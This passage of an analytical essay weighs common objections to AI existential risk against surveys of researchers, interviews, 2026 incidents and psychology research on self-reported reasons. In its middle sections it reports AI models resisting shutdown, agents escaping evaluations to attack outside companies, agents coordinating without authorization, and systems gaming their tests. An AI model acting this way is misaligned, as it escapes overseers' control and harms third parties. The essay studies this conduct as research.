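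Even a firm correlation would have several possible explanations. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about its risks, and people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with two much larger surveys by AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents who had thought a lot about the future of advanced AI gave a median 9 percent chance that it would cause extinction or a similar disaster, and those who had thought little gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues warned that people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned.

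A skeptic could reverse the argument from unfamiliarity and say that worry comes from not understanding how AI systems work, since Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Many researchers think something similar. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have had the general public in mind.

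### A randomized reading test

Field also ran an experiment, which could have shown cause and effect. A program assigned each participant at random to one of four short readings:

- an excerpt on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's warning about future technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
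- a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, as a baseline for comparison

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

If unfamiliarity caused most of the doubt, an introduction to the arguments should have reduced it. Field took the small changes as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and may be defensive. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people finished the survey, about 22 for each text. A test that small could easily miss a real shift of half a point on the five-point scale, so it gives little evidence either way about whether information would persuade skeptics.

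Some participants described what they found implausible in their reading. One objected to drawing conclusions from a trend line, saying that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest possible length. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field's nine statements don't cover either complaint, since both are about the quality of the argument rather than about what AI will do.

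### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) put a version of the alignment argument to a much larger group of researchers. They read a passage in which Russell says that the main worry is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that the machine's goals may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and gather resources, because both help it carry out its task. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

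The argument in the AI Impacts survey roughly combines Gates's alignment problem argument and instrumental incentives argument. AI Impacts asked respondents whether it "points at an important problem", how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. An earlier team that included AI Impacts researchers asked the same questions in 2016 and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The most recent published answers are in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

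| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| More valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
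| Harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The share who dismissed the problem fell from 30 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2023. Part of the change could come from wording, because the 2016 report lists the fourth answer as "an important problem", without "very". Between 2022 and 2023, the shares who dismissed the problem and who called it one of the most important in the field both fell. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from authors at two conferences to authors in six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones.

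In 2023, 86 percent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, but only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Many researchers who accept the argument evidently don't think it should change what they or their colleagues do. Gates had also spoken with people who agreed with the arguments but said they had other priorities.

The 2022 survey is also a useful check on Gates's results because AI Impacts contacted authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, nearly the same population Gates had drawn from a few months earlier. Of those who answered the question, 82 percent said Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, whereas 58 percent of Gates's respondents called the alignment problem argument valid at some point. The wording probably explains much of the difference. A person can think an argument points at an important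 problem without accepting its conclusion, and Gates had asked whether the failures would be dangerous. Some impressive AI systems had also appeared between the interviews and the survey.

AI Impacts' samples are better than Field's. Its 2023 survey got responses from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those it contacted at working email addresses, and 1,322 answered the question about the importance of Russell's problem. AI Impacts offered each person $50 and checked whether some groups were less likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but seniority made little difference to how many expected an extremely bad outcome.

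The question on Russell's argument doesn't show which part a doubter rejects. Someone who answers "not a real problem" may think that engineers can specify goals well enough, that machines won't seek power, or that people will always be able to stop them. In 2023, AI Impacts also listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. This is some evidence that many researchers who call the problem important are less convinced by Russell's second point, about seeking power.

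Field's statements left out the objection that misuse is the bigger problem, but a question from AI Impacts bears on it. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. Ranked by extreme concern, both came above the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals, which were seventh and tenth. Many other researchers therefore seem to share the view of the 17 people who told Gates that misuse was the bigger problem. Grace and colleagues caution that people may have rated a scenario highly because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

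### Asking researchers for their reasons

AI Impacts did collect some reasons in its 2022 survey. After most groups of questions, people could use an optional box to write which considerations had been important to their answers. AI Impacts also asked what they thought the most important misunderstandings were, and why they disagreed with typical researchers about when advanced AI would arrive. Its results pages for 2022 and 2023 give figures for the numerical and multiple-choice answers but no breakdown of the written ones. Categorizing the written answers would be laborious, but it would show what a large sample of researchers say in their own words, without an interviewer arguing back.

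Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she describes the results as "coming soon".

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a more recent three-year project, follows the opinions of computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the question behind it, "Why do they believe what they do", and the complaint that earlier surveys rarely quantified expert opinion thoroughly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth round, in April and May 2026, covered AI timelines, AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, and its effects on people's ability to think creatively and form relationships. Repeated forecasts from one panel can show when opinion changes, but to learn which objection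 a skeptic has given up, someone would have to put the same objections to the same people again months or years later. Field's respondents rated his statements twice, but only a few minutes apart.

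## Which objections recur, and how later evidence bears on them

Most of the objections depend on claims about what AI systems are like and how people will handle them, and there are now four years of evidence about those claims. Nobody has gone back to ask the skeptics of 2022 which objections they have dropped. The table compares ten objections across the sources. Its column for specialists combines AI Impacts' five interviews from 2019, McLean's 17 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and the 25 by Field and colleagues. "Yes" marks an objection that a source includes without counting it.

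| Objection | Gates's 97 researchers | Trötzmüller's 22 skeptics | Specialists, 2019 to 2025 | Published lists | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off or needs a missing ingredient | 41 gave a date more than 50 years away; 30 said never | Yes | Hanson in 2019; technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of 25 interviews in 2025 | Yampolskiy | Field: 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about |
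| Testing or ordinary research will fix the problems | Two of the five common reasons for rejecting the alignment problem argument | Yes, mostly as trust in the people working on it | Shah and Gleave in 2019 | Yampolskiy | Not asked |
| AI will be a tool with no drive to preserve itself | One of the two most common reasons for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument | Yes | Shah in 2019, in part | Yampolskiy; Koçak and colleagues, in six arguments | Field: 37% expected tools without goals |
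| People can oversee AI or switch it off | The other most common reason | Yes | Davis in 2019 | Yampolskiy; Swoboda and colleagues | Field: 35% agreed |
| Misuse or other risks matter more | Misuse 17; other large risks 11 | Yes for other risks; he excluded deliberate misuse | Davis in 2019; Belrose in McLean's interviews | Yampolskiy | AI Impacts in 2023: 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about each of two forms of misuse |
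| Humans have alignment problems too | One of the five common reasons | No heading for it | Not reported | AI Impacts, as a point about corporations | Not asked |
| Intelligence brings little power | Rare | Yes | Davis in 2019 | AI Impacts | Not asked |
| Perfect alignment isn't needed | One of the five common reasons | No heading for it | Not reported | Not among Yampolskiy's 35 | Not asked |
| The movement's beliefs come from a few thinkers | Not a common reason | Yes | 4 of McLean's 17 said members deferred too much | Not among Yampolskiy's 35 | Not asked |
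| Safety work slows research | Not a common reason | No heading for it | Not reported | Yampolskiy | Field: 17% agreed |

The first five objections appear in almost every kind of source, but some sources drew on others. Field wrote his survey statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts, and Trötzmüller and Gates took most of the objections in *AI Safety Arguments* from the same interviews. Four sets are more or less independent: the 2019 interviews, Yampolskiy's 2021 list, Gates's interviews and Trötzmüller's. All four include each of the five objections, at least in part, which is good evidence that a skeptic who has never read the literature will come up with them.

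Other objections depend on who is speaking. Complaints about the movement's few leading thinkers came from people inside effective altruism or AI safety, because outsiders had no reason to think about its leaders. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted that society would stay stable long enough to build AGI. Yampolskiy, who worked from published texts, lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" and "Let's Gamble". Neither matches one of Trötzmüller's headings or the common reasons that researchers gave Gates. People seem to defend such positions more readily in essays than in conversation.

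### AGI is far off or needs a missing ingredient

The case for a long timeline doesn't depend on any single failure of AI systems. The interviewee who told Trötzmüller about a missing ingredient could accept that GPT-3 succeeded and still say that nobody was closer to finding it. Forecasters had for decades expected machines to take over translation, but another interviewee, a translator, still had to correct the machines' mistakes.

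People who answer the objection that AGI is too far off to worry about usually accept that its arrival date is unknown. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can rule out an early arrival, and that safety methods may take even longer to develop than AGI, so people will need the time even if AGI is far off. AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about AI now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

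Later measurements have gone against the skeptics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it calls measurements above that length unreliable. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected systems to reach 40-hour tasks around spring 2027. If task length doubled every four months from the Mythos figure, systems would have reached 40 hours by about September 2026, though no one can yet check this.

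METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear definition of success, so someone who believes in a missing ingredient could call them the wrong test. The ARC Prize Foundation meets that complaint by building puzzles that are easy for people and that a system can't have practiced. In March 2026 the best system scored 0.5 percent on the foundation's newest set, ARC-AGI-3, which people solve completely. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September under the foundation's standard conditions, though the foundation still declined to call it AGI.

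Skeptics have better evidence from workplaces and laboratories. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI may turn out to lack something like the judgment to tell a good result from a bad one, which several people told Field would be the hard part.

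If AI doubled the pace of AI research, that would also be hard to miss, and nobody has shown a sustained doubling. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. But the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra did not break the trend. Either the help has not yet sped up research much, or each new advance takes more work than the last. The neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed in 2022 had predicted something like the second.

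Expert forecasts have also moved, but less than the measurements. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would arrive by 2050. Someone who held both opinions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which required a system to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

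That median, 2050, is only 24 years away, though people often cite it as a reason for calm. Just 23 of Gates's 97 researchers named any date within 50 years. One of Trötzmüller's skeptics called 50 to 60 years a short timeline and said that investing in AI safety would make "a lot of sense" if AGI came that soon. By that standard, what counts as a cautious forecast in 2026 is a reason to invest. Forecasters have mostly abandoned the claim that AGI is a century or more away. It is still respectable to claim that AGI won't arrive within five or ten years, but that is a much weaker reason to leave the problem alone.

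### Developers will find and fix problems through testing

One objection is that engineers test a system before they release it, and a dangerous one would probably misbehave in small ways first. Shah gave the most careful version in 2019, in which he expected researchers to fix the cause of each failure and not only its symptom. People reason the same way about other technologies, and the argument doesn't require anyone to foresee the failures.

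The researchers who trusted in testing said companies would give up valuable products because of test results, and one company has since done so. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In August it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

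The main reply is that a test shows only how a system behaves while people can still stop it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, divides history at the moment when an AI could really betray its makers. It argues that researchers can apply what they learn before that moment to what comes after only through an untested theory of how minds change in between. Every failure so far has happened before that moment, so none can confirm or refute this. It is a strong argument against relying on testing alone, but it doesn't include an estimate of how inaccurate such theories would be, and engineers sometimes correctly predict how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried.

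Testing also has more ordinary weaknesses, for which there is direct evidence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers depend on companies to volunteer access to their models, and that this access is brief and limited. One person Axios interviewed said of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side", and also warned about models that game their tests. If a system has learned to pass a test, its result is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. In September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would help with access, although the evaluators would still be there by invitation.

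In July 2026, a security evaluation at OpenAI caused harm when agents that were supposed to be isolated left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations in badly configured evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

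Shah's condition about fixing causes deserves the most attention. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another agent reached an outside service from a training run that was meant to be closed off, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models. One recurrence doesn't prove that OpenAI had treated only the symptom, since the details differed, but it makes it less plausible that noticing a failure is most of the work of fixing it.

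Some people who take safety seriously would keep a modified version of the objection. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that AI safety "will not be solved on its own" and that detecting bad behavior matters more than preventing it. On that view, testing and monitoring can succeed, but only if people deliberately work on them. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed had assumed that someone else was doing this work. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) suggests telling such people how much smaller, slower and less funded the safety community is than the community building the systems.

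### AI systems will be tools that don't try to preserve themselves

A system acquires the tendencies that its training rewards, and no sensible designer would reward a system for staying switched on. Designers can also limit what a system does. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees gave the example of a program that identifies handwritten numbers, which has no way to take over anything, whatever its goal. Another thought it would be "quite easy" to write an objective that forbids gathering resources.

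In 2022, Gates's reply that staying on helps with almost any task was an argument about hypothetical machines, but researchers have since tested it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave leading models simple tasks in a setting where a mechanism would shut them down partway through. Some models interfered with the mechanism so that they could finish, even when instructed not to, and under some conditions did so in up to 97 percent of runs.

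This result goes directly against the interviewee who told Trötzmüller that avoiding shutdown could not become a step in a system's plan under anything like current methods. It is weaker evidence for a drive to survive, because the models had an assigned task and an instruction that conflicted with it, and they may have learned in training that finishing the task is what counts. A skeptic can reasonably call this a flaw in how developers rank instructions, which better training might remove. However, the instrumental incentives argument requires only a task and an obstacle to completing it.

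The July attack fits the same description. METR investigated it independently and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had asked for an attack on an outside company, and nothing METR reported suggests that the agents cared about their own future. They went well beyond their authorization while pursuing a goal that people had given them.

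More capable systems may do this more often. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, entirely in simulation and with some of OpenAI's safeguards turned off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both were doing security work that involved carrying out attacks, so systems given other kinds of work might never show the behavior.

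Developers' own assessments have favored the skeptics. In an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not completely negligible, risk that its models from that summer would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. It was fairly confident that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and could not have carried out complicated sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring answer, but it has also published many embarrassing findings about its own models. However, the judgment about sabotage depends on limits to the models' abilities, which have receded quickly.

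The distinction between a tool and an agent has changed too. The program that reads handwritten numbers is as safe as the interviewee said, but the leading companies now build and sell systems that pursue a goal over many hours, because customers want work done without having to direct every step.

### People can oversee AI systems or switch them off

One objection is that an AI trying to resist people would face organizations with far more resources, and would have to avoid arousing their suspicion for a long time. Trötzmüller's interviewees said that several operators would watch any important system, so bribing one of them wouldn't be enough. They also said a person would always examine the system's solution, perhaps on a different machine, before anyone carried it out. One interviewee thought ordinary security was already good enough to prevent a machine from blocking its own shutdown.

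So far people have been able to stop every system that misbehaved. OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, stopped the affected training run in September, and paused much of its other work. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that an AI would escape its developers' control and stay out still has no example. This is the best evidence for the objection, and the systems that were stopped were among the most capable in the world.

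The details of the July attack are less reassuring, because an off switch helps only if people know they should use it. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the attack began, and the victim reported the attack first.

The skeptics' premise that a single machine would face millions of cooperating people has also failed. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization in July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were copies working for a few days and were far weaker than human civilization, but AI agents can evidently cooperate too.

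The expectation that a person would check each solution before anyone used it fit the software of 2022 fairly well. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic says that people still supervise the research Claude leads. They now have a large volume of work to supervise, which makes it easier to miss something. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research, at which point "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

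That remark is about what people will choose, and the disagreement is increasingly about this too. The off switch works, but using it costs money and may help a rival. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Seven months later, OpenAI paused anyway. Skeptics can point to OpenAI's pause and their opponents to Anthropic's change of policy, but neither case shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing the race for good.

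Some people who accept the danger think humanity could survive losing this contest. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If so, the switch doesn't have to work every time. Like the claim about testing before and after, this one concerns a balance of power that has never existed, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence for or against it.

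### Misuse or other risks matter more

Criminals and governments already want to do harm, so concern about misuse requires no theory about what machines will want. Misuse also doesn't require AGI. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, who called the AGI problem "staggeringly unlikely", thought that targeted advertising and the way Facebook had divided society already showed "quite high levels of AI", and wanted efforts to focus on the safety of such narrow systems. Another objected that people focused on AGI were overlooking catastrophes that powerful narrow systems might cause.

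The evidence for misuse has grown a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, and it restricted access to the model's full capabilities. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Seventeen researchers told Gates that misuse was the bigger problem, and developers now take misuse seriously enough to limit their own products.

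Researchers who put misuse first did not necessarily rank the dangers correctly, because evidence for misalignment also grew in the same period. The incidents of July and September began without anyone intending harm. Before 2026, these researchers could say that only misuse had real cases behind it, but that is no longer true.

The two dangers are also harder to separate than the objection assumes. Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against skepticism. He reasoned that someone might refute each story about how a well-meant system goes wrong, but nothing could be done about a person who sets out to build a dangerous one. If he is right, anyone who fears misuse already has a reason to fear powerful autonomous systems. He went too far in saying that nothing could be done, since governments do restrict other dangerous technologies with some success. A model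 that exceeds a well-meaning user's instructions could also exceed a malicious user's, and do more damage than that user intended.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives a different reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, arguing that extinction would be so catastrophic that it requires special attention even while experts disagree about its probability, if only to make sure that the probability is infinitesimal. In the same passage he says that threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention too. His argument justifies some work on extinction risk but doesn't settle how much. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees called the case for AI risk an instance of Pascal's mugging, in which a huge stake is supposed to make up for a lack of evidence. That objection was stronger when the evidence consisted of thought experiments.

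Some people object that nuclear war, pandemics or malaria should come before AI risk. The incidents don't settle this objection because none of them shows whether safety research lowers that risk. A donor who learned everything that happened in 2026 could raise their estimate of the risk from AI tenfold and still prefer to fund bed nets against malaria.

### Facts that have changed and judgments that have not

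Some objections depended on facts that no longer hold. Littman, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, argued years ago that proposing safety mechanisms for AGI was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Researchers can now study systems that pursue long tasks, game their tests and exceed their instructions, and can develop safety mechanisms for them, even if later systems turn out quite different. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed said they would need to see examples in existing systems before working on alignment, and those examples now exist.

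One of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted that AI would improve itself and asked, "Why would we give an AI access to its own code". Companies have done this because it saves time. Another interviewee thought it far-fetched that an AI could talk a stranger into helping it steal money. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Raising money for a cause is easier than recruiting an accomplice, but the interviewee had treated persuasion itself as the obstacle.

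At least one change favors the skeptics. Users now state their wishes in ordinary language, and the systems usually understand what they mean, as Alex Turner told McLean. The researchers who said that nobody would give a CEO AI a crude formula for profit were closer to the truth than the story they were responding to. The failures of 2026 were different, because the agents seemed to understand the assignment but overstepped its limits.

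Other objections were judgments from the start, and later evidence has hardly changed them. Whether intelligence brings much power in an unpredictable world is as open as it was in 2022, because no system has tried to use its intelligence against determined opposition for long. People also still disagree about what AI lacks. Erik Larson, a critic whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, thinks that AGI needs abductive inference, or reasoning to the most likely explanation, and one of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought that AI lacked the motivation to progress that evolution had. Neither is easy to test for, so people who hold these views can say that each new ability didn't require what they think is missing. People also still differ over how much evidence they need before acting. One interviewee had heard the claim that a single rogue AI is equivalent to the world's entire nuclear arsenal,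 and told Trötzmüller they would believe it "only when I see an AI destroy a city".

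## Whether the recorded objections are the reasons skeptics hold

Events can prove an objection wrong and leave the person who raised it just as skeptical, if the objection wasn't what made them skeptical in the first place. This can happen in three ways:

- The person made the objection up on the spot. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed had only a minute or two to find something to say.
- The interviewer's framing drew it out. People who replied that perfect alignment isn't needed were answering a question with the word "exactly" in it, and might never have thought about perfection otherwise.
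- The real reason is social or professional, and the person didn't mention it.

A reader who commented on Trötzmüller's study gave a social reason for their own past skepticism. They hadn't disagreed with the argument for instrumental incentives. They believed the danger depended on details of machine learning they didn't know, and most of the people they knew who did understand machine learning weren't worried. Trusting better-informed friends is sensible, but no reply about loss functions would have changed this person's mind. An interviewer who asked them what was wrong with the argument might have recorded one of the usual objections instead.

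Whether an objection is a skeptic's real reason matters to field-builders and anyone else who wants to predict what would change skeptics' minds. A reader who only wants to know whether AI is dangerous can ignore the question, because an argument made up on the spot can still be a good one. People who worry about AI may also give reasons that they invented, took from the interviewer's question, or use to hide a wish to agree with their friends.

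### Research on self-reported reasons

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people know the causes of their own judgments, and the best-known answer is pessimistic. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

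Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a judgment often infer the reason from what would usually cause such a judgment, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. Their explanation will be right if the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it is easy to miss or seems too silly to matter.

An experiment with a job application tested whether people know what influences their judgments. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged the applicant and reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true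 effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, the correlation for their reports was −0.31, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. The readers seemed to know no more than the outsiders about what had influenced them.

Objections to AI risk can be tested by whether outsiders could have guessed them. The overlap between Yampolskiy's 2021 list and Gates's interviews suggests that skeptics arrive at the same objections independently, but we would also expect the same overlap if people asked about AI drew on a common stock of plausible reasons not to worry.

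Nisbett and Wilson's account also suggests that people may unknowingly leave out social reasons. They cited experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Latané and Darley asked their subjects "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects kept denying it. Seeing hundreds of calm colleagues may likewise make an AI researcher calmer, and the researcher may sincerely attribute that calm to the state of the technology.

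Swedish psychologists later got similar results with a card trick. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. In the version described in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), people noticed only about 28 percent of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. By analogy, a fluent, specific answer to "why don't you find this argument convincing?" doesn't prove that the speaker is reporting the real cause of their doubt.

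### The case for trusting people's reasons

Critics have challenged both the evidence and the conclusion. A reanalysis of the job-application study found that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about the stocking study, objects on philosophical grounds that introspection concerns only the process of deciding, not the causes of the decision. A shopper might correctly describe how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position affected her.

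Gates's transcripts are better evidence of the considerations researchers had in mind than of what caused their attitudes. A researcher who says "current methods break down outside their training" may be accurately reporting a consideration they weighed, even if their attitude came from an adviser who laughed at the subject.

The strongest evidence in favor of self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or movies to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They calculated from the choices how much weight each person had given to each attribute, then compared these weights with the person's own account. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies,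 higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders, who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. The people who made the choices were more accurate, which suggests that they knew something about their own thinking that observers couldn't infer. Earlier studies assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but only 40 percent of these participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as relying on a single attribute, so the older method probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

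Participants choosing homes in this experiment were much better placed to know their own reasons than the researchers Gates interviewed. They saw the nine attributes on the screen, made 100 choices, and answered the questions immediately afterward. An interviewee makes one judgment about whether AI is dangerous, has no fixed list of attributes to consider, and may have formed the underlying attitude years before. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time. The experiment's participants were also worse at describing how they had combined the attributes than at saying which ones mattered. By analogy, a skeptic who names distant timelines as important is probably more reliable than one who explains exactly how timelines, oversight and misuse combined to produce a conclusion.

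The way an interviewer asks also matters. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the photograph trick. When asked an ordinary question about their choice, people mostly missed the swap, as before. For some choices, an interviewer instead left the photograph face down and asked what the person had seen, heard and felt while choosing, leading them back to the experience whenever they slipped into general explanations. After these guided interviews, people noticed 80 percent of the swaps. The interviews may have helped mainly by fixing the chosen face in memory, which isn't the same as revealing why people liked it. Even so, patient questions about a particular moment seem to get closer to a person's thinking than asking "why?" does.

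### How settled the views were in 2022

A person who has held an objection for years should repeat it consistently and should not drop it after one conversation. By that standard, many of the views Gates recorded were provisional. Of the 93 people who said when or whether AGI would come, 21 gave more than one answer in less than an hour. Nine of the 30 who said AGI would never come also gave a date for it, though four of those dates were more than 200 years away, which is close to "never" in practice.

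The 24 people who said they had changed their minds had not necessarily given up an objection, because the question covered anything in the interview.

In Gates's follow-up in July 2022, 51 percent of those who replied reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Almost all of the 12 who reported a new action at work had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. People new to a subject are the most likely to have come up with their objections during the conversation, and it makes sense that they were also the most likely to act differently afterwards.

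People who had never called the alignment problem argument valid reported lasting effects more often than those who had. Shermohammed and Gates thought this meant that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. Alternatively, people who agreed at once may have had less to reconsider. If the rejections had been firm, the people who rejected the argument should have been affected least. But the gap was about 15 percentage points, and with groups of 47 and 33 people, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

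Of the recorded objections, long timelines are the most likely to be a reason skeptics actually held. Interviewees who put AGI more than 200 years away were less likely than others to report a lasting effect or a new action from the interview, and interest in alignment research fell as people's estimates got longer. We would expect this if a distant date was keeping them from worrying. But only about a dozen people gave estimates that long, and some who thought AGI would never come reported new actions anyway.

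### What a control group would have added

Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much Gates's interviews contributed to the reported 51 percent. The replies came after months of striking progress in AI, and someone who saw the new systems in April might have become more concerned without speaking to Gates. Interviewees may also have said yes out of politeness to their interviewer.

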